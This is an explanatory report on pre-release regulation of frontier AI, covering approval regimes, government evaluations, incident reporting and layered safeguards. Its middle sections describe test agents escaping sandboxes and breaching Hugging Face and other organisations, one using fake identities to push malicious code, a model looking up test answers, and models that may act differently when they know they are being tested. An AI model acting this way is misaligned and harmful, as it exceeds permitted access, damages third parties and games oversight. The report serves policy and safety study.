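# Finding AI risks, developing mitigations and requiring them before release

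## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Pre-release regulation of advanced AI is a proposed form of government oversight in which a company must deal with the known dangers of a powerful AI model before anyone outside the company can use it. A government first identifies a risk from advanced models, such as their use in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Developers, researchers or government engineers then devise and test measures to reduce it. Finally, the law requires companies to apply those measures before they release a model.

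An invented example shows the sequence. A government laboratory recruits forty people who know nothing about hacking and asks them to shut down a replica of a hospital's computer network. Twenty have a new AI model, and the other twenty have only a search engine. After two days, eleven people with the model have succeeded, and nobody with only the search engine has. The model's developer then builds a filter that checks each request and answer and blocks those that amount to an attack. Professional hackers find two gaps in the filter, the developer closes them, and when the laboratory repeats the trial, nobody succeeds. The regulator then requires companies to include that filter, or something that works at least as well, before releasing any model that does as well on the hospital trial as this one first did.

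The hospital trial is an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold up. A *mitigation* is anything that lowers a risk, whether in the model, around it or in the outside world, so a hospital's offline backups count as one. The filter is a *safeguard*, a mitigation built into a model or into the service through which people use it. A *covered model* is one that a given rule applies to, which in this example means any model that does as well on the trial.

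The steps have to follow one another quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law.

### From training to release

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Few companies can make one, so a regulator could plausibly examine these models one by one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of making one at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms able to do so at five to ten.

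The developer first trains the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips for months. This adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy of it has the model. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones, runs evaluations, and adds filters and monitoring. Meanwhile, the developer's staff may already be using the model. This *internal use*, a company's use of a model before or instead of release, can last for months.

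*Release* means making the model available outside the company that built it. The company can sell access, put the model in a public product, or publish the weights. In the first two cases, the model stays on computers the company controls, so the company can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. A model with published weights is called an *open-weight model*. Anyone can run and alter it, and the company cannot recall it.

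A regulator could step in at any of these points. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, would have it do so at nearly all of them. Before training, the developer would need authorisation and would have to submit a timetable, a forecast of the model's capabilities and a plan for keeping the weights secure. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The experiments would follow, and a model that passed would get a certificate stating how the developer could deploy it and what the developer had to keep monitoring.

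Most of the attention since then has gone to the last check, just before release, which comes too late to prevent harm that models cause during earlier testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts one such case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

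### Who must prove what, and when

Under *approval regulation*, a developer may not sell a product until a regulator has evaluated test evidence and approved the product. The developer carries the burden of proof, and doubt counts against release. The developer can present the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*Notification* is a weaker requirement, under which the developer must inform the regulator before release but doesn't need permission. A worried regulator therefore has to find both a reason and a legal power to intervene. Developers may still have to provide extensive information. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, one Senate bill would require them to disclose their data, weights and architecture before deployment.

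With *self-certification*, the developer declares that it meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards, if at all. Anthropic (2026), for example, proposes a framework for federal law in which a developer would certify each year that it had complied with its own safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Much then depends on what the developer wrote in its safety framework. Many companies already have one, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found that these frameworks follow the logic of the three steps. They set out the capability levels that call for new mitigations and the conditions under which the company would halt deployment, both of which the companies chose themselves.

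Under *liability after the fact*, a developer does not have to prove anything before release. A person who is harmed can sue, and typically has to show that the product caused the harm and that the company was at fault. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful, but damages beyond what it could pay add no further incentive.

| Regime | Developer's duty before release | Who must make the case | If the regulator does nothing |
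|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | Submit test evidence and wait for a yes | The developer, before release | The model stays unreleased |
| Notification | Inform the regulator | The regulator, if it objects | Release goes ahead |
| Self-certification | Declare compliance | The developer by its own word; the regulator in any later check | Release goes ahead |
| Liability after the fact | None specific to release | The injured party, after the harm | Release goes ahead |

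Approval regimes often have a *review clock*, a legal time limit for the regulator's decision. Some add *deemed clearance*, which grants permission automatically if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. A regulator with too few staff can then clear models that it has not finished examining.

Three public bodies come up often in these debates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, but as of December 2026 only when developers agree. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests them for its government and is not a regulator. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

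Actual proposals tend not to fit a single row of the table. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers of the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend mitigations, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, concluded that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Anthropic proposes giving the government power to "block or deter" deployment. Amodei likens this to aviation, but the enforcement option in Anthropic's framework is not quite approval regulation, because developers would not have to wait for approval and the agency would need grounds to block deployment, such as an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

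### Why act before release

The developer knows more about its model than anyone else because it chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the failures. At a Senate hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that outsiders did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. *Certified Safe* argues that approval regulation gives a company a reason to produce safety evidence and hand it over, because the company must persuade a regulator. It also points out that the developer collects most of the reward from a successful model, while a large population shares the risk.

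The argument from knowledge is limited because the developer may not know what its model can do either. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called this the unexpected capabilities problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly, and nobody can test for every task a general-purpose model might perform. A duty to disclose what the company knows would miss these cases, so someone with access to the model has to look for them.

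A separate reason is that some harms are permanent. Anthropic limits its proposal to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three, because it says harm from these would be severe and "difficult to reverse". Liability works poorly in such cases. A court can order a company to compensate people after a data breach, but compensation can't undo an epidemic, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

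A recall order would also do little to contain a dangerous model once its weights are public. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research showed that the imitation was weaker than the original. The team later took its model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

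The argument is much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards once problems appear. But someone still has to notice the problems in time, and thieves could steal the weights before or after release.

### The case for regulating use instead

The main objection assumes that most harms appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the 2023 hearing that AI should be regulated "at the point of risk", by which she meant the point where technology meets society. On this view, the law should regulate systems such as a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's lending system, and a general review of the underlying model will miss the important harms.

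Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this. A model that can write a company's newsletter can also write propaganda, and the developer cannot know in advance which it will be used for. Users also discover things that testers missed. They found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. The paper quotes Amodei's remark that a developer must deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. OpenAI makes a related argument for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models in successive versions, and wants any review to allow for it.

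The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. Discrimination in lending depends almost entirely on context, so a laboratory test would reveal little about it. But detailed help with a biological weapon is dangerous if any malicious user gets it, and waiting for evidence from use means waiting for an attack. The objection's premise therefore supports sector rules for harms like lending discrimination and continued monitoring of every released model, but it gives no good reason to skip testing whether a model helps with weapons before release.

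Timing the requirements is difficult. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A regulator who acts early may write rules for the wrong danger, while one who waits may act only after the model's weights are in circulation. A wrong or slow review also means lost benefits.

### Where the idea came from

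The proposal reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In testimony broadcast by PBS, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away from those who broke safety standards. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* reported that Marcus's agency would also monitor systems after release and recall flawed ones. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. He also doubted that government could respond quickly and with enough expertise.

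The paper by Anderljung and colleagues, from the same year, turned the idea into a programme. Its contributors came from universities and policy institutes and from AI developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed three building blocks:

- **Standards:** a process for writing safety requirements and revising them as the technology changes.
- **Visibility:** registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators can see what developers are doing.
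- **Compliance:** means of enforcement, from voluntary certification through fines to licences for deploying a model and perhaps for developing one.

The paper did not call for immediate licensing. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that premature rules might be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change. It also acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust, comprehensive set of evaluations for applying the standards.

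Legislatures took up transparency first. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison running to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws in that period because it was uncertain what form the risks would take. By June 2026 he considered the risks clear enough to justify binding tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. OpenAI's blueprint, published about a week earlier, was milder than Altman's 2023 request for an agency that could take away licences. It proposed an evaluator with no power to stop a release.

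The third step, the legal requirement, remained the least developed. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a summer 2026 survey by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found no law or proposal that required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This is slightly overstated for the proposals, because Anthropic's enforcement option would let an agency seek fines or a halt to further deployments if an evaluation found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place.

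## How a government finds out that a model is dangerous

A government can test a model itself, read the results of other people's tests, or rely on staff placed inside the company that makes it. It can also learn from incident reports, whistleblowers, and intelligence on how criminals and hostile states use AI. All of these channels have large gaps. In 2026, models under test broke into the computers of real organisations, and one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

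### Government tests

Developers give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. They frequently supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, because evaluators can learn little about a model's knowledge if it refuses to answer. Evaluators then measure the model's skills that matter for national security, in classified facilities if necessary. Specialists from across government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

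The result is an estimate of what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to get past requires separate tests. The estimate may be too low if testers miss an ability that users later discover, or too high if, for example, the model looks up answers. When CAISI analysed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online.

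The UK's AISI also tests models with some safeguards switched off, but it looks for a wider range of risks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote in its first year, includes the effects of AI on users and society as well as weapons, hacking and autonomous action. Testing starts with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in dangerous abilities, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. Subject experts spend several weeks on the most worrying models, sometimes running an experiment with human volunteers. Testing a model at every stage would take more than a month.

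AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But AISI wrote in that early paper that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments with volunteers are slow, but they come closest to measuring whether a model makes people more dangerous than they already are. The largest public such experiment in a biology laboratory came from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models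 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

The volunteers worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The people who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many volunteers completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 volunteers with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for significance. Volunteers with AI also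 got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

This is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models probably did not give novices a huge advantage, but may well have given them a moderate one.

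The trial is still valuable because it showed a gap between the models' scores on written tests and their usefulness in the laboratory. The models outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so a government that looked only at the benchmarks would have expected them to help a great deal. In the laboratory, they often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

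The laboratory work ended in August 2025 but the paper appeared in February 2026, a delay that is a problem for a regulator who needs to act quickly. By the time it appeared, the developers had newer models, and the result is weak evidence about those models or about people with more practice in using AI. The volunteers also had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up first.

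### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July break-in at Hugging Face by *agents* (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and the earlier trouble behind it. In May and June, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and stop them from communicating with each other. In July, OpenAI ran 898 very hard hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck on those 198 looked for answers elsewhere, pooled what they found, and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained limited private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

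One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May. But the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a security incident on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and its investigators made the connection the next day. The company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21, about eight weeks after the sighting in May. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not switched it on for these evaluations. It later found that the system's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

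By July 31, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents reached more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The OECD's entry in a public incident database, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), counts four affected platforms besides Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding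 between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic soon revised both the count and the explanation. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, it found a batch that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they believed their surroundings were simulated. But when researchers replayed the worst transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still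 attacked, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied on their statements about what they believed.

A government that had acted on the July report would therefore have relied on the wrong number of incidents and an explanation that was too favorable to the models. Early disclosure is still useful because other companies can only check for the same problem once they have heard of it. But a first report should be open to correction, and someone outside the company should see the transcripts.

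AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, for which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no evidence of lasting damage.

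### How much a clean test proves

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 in 100,000. If every run has that same probability *p* of an incident, the probability of seeing at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who ran the test 1,000 times would have had about a 2% chance of seeing the problem.

By the same formula, if *n* runs produce no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the upper 95% bound. At that rate, *n* runs would produce no incidents only about 5% of the time. This is because, for small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 0.05 when *pn* is almost exactly 3.

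| Runs in the test | Chance of at least one incident, if the true rate is 3 in 141,006 | Upper 95% bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 19% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 141,000 | 95% | 2 in 100,000 |

So a developer would need about 141,000 clean runs to rule out the rate that Anthropic first found, about 2 in 100,000. A rate that low can still matter, because a popular model may carry out millions of tasks, and a million similar runs would produce about 20 incidents.

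AISI's figures show that a small test can easily mislead. Claude Mythos 5 had nine bad runs in 43, or about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, or about 3%. The other five models had none, but they shared only 44 runs, so the upper bound on the group's rate is about 7%, and they may be no safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of this assumes that the runs were independent and alike, but they were not. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, because one model attacked the same company in four separate attempts at the same exercise. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate. More importantly, the rate depends heavily on the exercise. When Anthropic recreated the situation behind the worst incident as a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At a rate of 80%, two runs have a 96% chance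 of revealing the problem.

A few runs of the right exercise are therefore more useful than 100,000 runs of the wrong ones, but somebody has to think of the right exercise first. Anthropic had never tried one that both had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the surroundings were real, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this serious. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a pass may show only that a model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested.

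### Outside evaluators and staff inside the company

Private evaluators such as METR and Irregular can try exercises that the developer hasn't thought of. They work with whatever access the developer grants and usually report to the developer, so a government sees the results only if the evaluator or the developer shares or publishes them. The Associated Press pointed out that the big AI companies can limit that access or stop using an evaluator. Outside evaluators can also make mistakes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises that the same contractor had built.

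An evaluator who works inside the company sees much more. Bank supervisors in the United States already keep examiners permanently in the largest banks, where they can read internal documents and question staff. At an AI developer, such an examiner could follow a model during training and internal use, long before any formal test. They might hear about something like the late May sighting at OpenAI and take it more seriously than a busy manager would.

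METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents is a temporary version of this. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators. But Anthropic invited METR, which has no legal power to demand documents. A government examiner could have that power, but would still miss whatever staff kept quiet about or failed to notice. An examiner who spends years in one company may also start to think as its staff do.

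### Incident reports

An incident report describes what a model actually did to somebody, which no test can do. But the authorities receive one only if someone notices the event, recognises that a model caused it, and tells them. In its July report, Anthropic said it had notified Irregular, the affected organisations, and the operators of a software library that one model had misused. It listed no government agency. After AISI's incident, by contrast, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre got a briefing the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

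Some American states now require reports. As signed in September 2025, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not meet that part of the definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, concluded that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and work out how to sort through it.

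The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in until August, and did so only because it had kept the transcripts and later searched them. Governments would learn of more incidents if a reporting rule also required developers to keep such records and search them regularly. Public databases like the OECD's can help researchers count cases, but only those that someone has disclosed.

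### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can tell a government about problems that a company is hiding or that its leaders have failed to take seriously. Staff often know about a problem long before it appears in any report. But one employee sees only part of the company and may misread what they see, and officials can't easily check a claim about a model they can't access. Employees also risk losing their jobs, and often valuable shares, if they speak up.

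As signed, SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job who finds evidence of such a danger would have to rely on more general employment law.

A single resignation can still attract the attention of senior officials. The Associated Press reported that President Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI development. The resignation may not have caused the changes, since reports of models attacking real organisations were already alarming the public. The warning was also general, and a regulator would need documents or test results to act against a particular model.

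### Intelligence on misuse

Developers watch their services for signs of abuse, police investigate crimes in which suspects used AI, and spy agencies monitor hostile governments. Together, their findings can show what real attackers are trying to do, which testers can otherwise only guess at. This information also improves the tests. AISI noted that a detailed model of how an attack might happen often depends on highly sensitive information about potential attackers, which a government body can get more easily than a private laboratory.

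The drawback is that by then the attack, or at least the planning, has already begun. Some misuse is also hard to detect. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer, and the traces of a break-in may not show whether a model helped, or which one. A request for help with a security flaw may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it.

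In June 2026, the federal government tried to learn more about the cyber threat through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

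### How a finding becomes official

The same order calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers learn of the assessments "as appropriate". Crossing the threshold does not stop a release, because the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

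The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model would not become a covered frontier model under the order even if a new trial found that it made novices five times as likely to produce a virus. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before they share a model with other trusted partners. That is enough time for automated tests and some manual probing, but not for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which volunteers spent eight weeks in the laboratory.

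The public knows little about how this works in practice. The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was complete but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

CAISI's findings have also become harder to see. A June 26 letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the agency had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, and asked the White House to let it continue. CAISI kept publishing some results for a while. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, includes figures from July 17. By November it had stopped publishing reports, according to the Associated Press. The agency, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards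 for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The government can reasonably keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers. But it could publish its conclusion without the method, as AISI did when it described its July incident and named the models involved. If it doesn't, a hospital or bank deciding whether to use a model has to rely on what the developer says about it.

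## How mitigations are developed and tested

Work on a mitigation starts with a written account of how the harm would happen. For example, to shut down a hospital with a model's help, an attacker has to get access to the model, get it to help, find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits the flaw, break in, and spread through the network before anyone notices. These steps are the *harmful pathway*, and the attack fails if any step fails.

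Different people can stop an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital at different points. The model's developer can control who uses the model and what it will help them do. Whoever maintains the software can fix the flaw before attackers exploit it. The hospital can separate its networks and keep its backups offline, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

The best place to interrupt the pathway is where doing so hinders attackers much more than everyone else. Such places are rare in cybersecurity. Defenders have to find flaws to repair them, so a model that refuses to look for flaws is useless to them as well as to attackers. Refusing to write working attack code hurts fewer defenders, although the professionals whom companies hire to break into their own systems need such code too.

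### The main kinds of mitigation

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it many examples and rewarding it for declining. But the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and a *jailbreak*, a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards, can bring it out. A more thorough approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or to use *unlearning*, which trains the finished model to lose a particular skill. Both methods can also remove knowledge that honest users need.

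The filter in the invented hospital trial would be a *classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers. Its advantage is that a developer can replace it without retraining the main model.

Other measures limit who can use the model and when. A developer can check customers' identities and their reasons for wanting access before granting it. It can also release the model in stages, starting with a few users and adding more as it gains confidence from monitoring. Neither measure helps if somebody steals the model's weights, so the developer also has to protect them from hackers and its own staff.

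Finally, some mitigations are made outside the AI model. Developers can fix software vulnerabilities, and companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders. These measures are often slow, but most other mitigations stop working once a model's weights are public.

| Mitigation | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Anyone with the skill can train the refusals away |
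| Removing dangerous knowledge | Holds up better, until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Classifiers | Users can run the model without them |
| Identity checks and limits on use | No longer apply to people who run their own copy |
| Staged release | The developer cannot return to an earlier stage |
| Security of the weights | Too late for this model |
| Repairs in the outside world | Still work |

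The kind of cheap retraining that the Stanford team gave LLaMA can also teach a model to stop refusing requests. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous an open-weight model will be should therefore try to remove its safeguards before testing it.

### Adding up the layers

Developers usually combine several safeguards because each one misses something. Suppose one classifier stops 90% of dangerous requests, and a second, which checks the model's answers, also stops 90%. The share that gets through both is the 10% that the first misses, multiplied by the fraction of those that the second also misses.

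If two classifiers each miss 10% of the cases they should catch, and they fail independently, 1% of those cases get past both. If the second catches half of what the first misses, 5% get through. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. A developer who tested each classifier separately and multiplied the miss rates would get 1% in all three situations, which could understate the true rate by up to a factor of ten.

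Developers can test the second layer of safeguards with the attacks that beat the first. Choosing layers that fail for different reasons also helps. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss the same harmful requests, such as those in a language the examples left out. By contrast, a forged identity document may get an attacker past an access check, but it won't help them get past a classifier.

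Even a 1% success rate per attempt is high if the attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes an account after five attempts, the chance of success with that account falls to about 5%, and an attacker would need about 20 accounts on average. Limits on repeated attempts therefore provide much of the protection, as long as opening a new account is difficult.

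Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and thousands of people can copy a working jailbreak once somebody publishes it. The developer therefore has to keep records and look for patterns across many requests and accounts. When Anthropic released its most capable models in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on them for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The policy includes business customers' data, which is a real drawback for customers with confidential work.

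### What experts expected in 2024

Evidence on mitigations consisted largely of opinion in 2024, when Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues described the measures' effectiveness as underexplored in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They compiled 27 measures from earlier literature and invited 303 experts to judge them, of whom 76 responded. Respondents rated each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

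Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and almost two-thirds put such audits in their top ten. Agreement was slightly higher for reporting safety incidents (70% to 91%) and lower for filtering inputs and outputs (51% to 84%).

These figures show what a group of specialists found plausible in 2024, not that audits reduce harm. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, and experts who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions rule out most of the ways an audit could fail.

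The three measures that stood out most were audits, incident reports and pre-release risk assessments. All three are ways of finding problems, and someone still has to develop the mitigations.

### Mythos: restricted access first

The best public evidence on developing mitigations comes from Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. By early June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help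 Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

Anthropic wrote in a May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Less than three weeks later, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners.

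Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. But it gave no numerical pass mark in either announcement, so an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from better safeguards and how much from a different view of what was good enough.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. If the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, the user still gets a useful answer, which makes it easier for the developer to set the classifiers strictly.

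Anthropic set very strict safeguards for biology. It had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons. Then it tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the model outperformed specialised systems without being specifically trained for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow block was enough. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model and promised to narrow the rule later.

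### Testing the safeguards

The easiest test is to give the model dangerous tasks and check whether the classifiers detect them. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers. This kind of test can rule out a worthless safeguard, but one that passes still needs harder testing.

Developers then pay people to try to break the safeguards. SC Media reported that nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on a wide range of dangerous requests, in a public contest with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Two methods worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and closer to ordinary security work. A private contest with 2,000 submissions produced nothing. The security company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware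 with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards and failed. Other outside testers did find a handful of jailbreaks.

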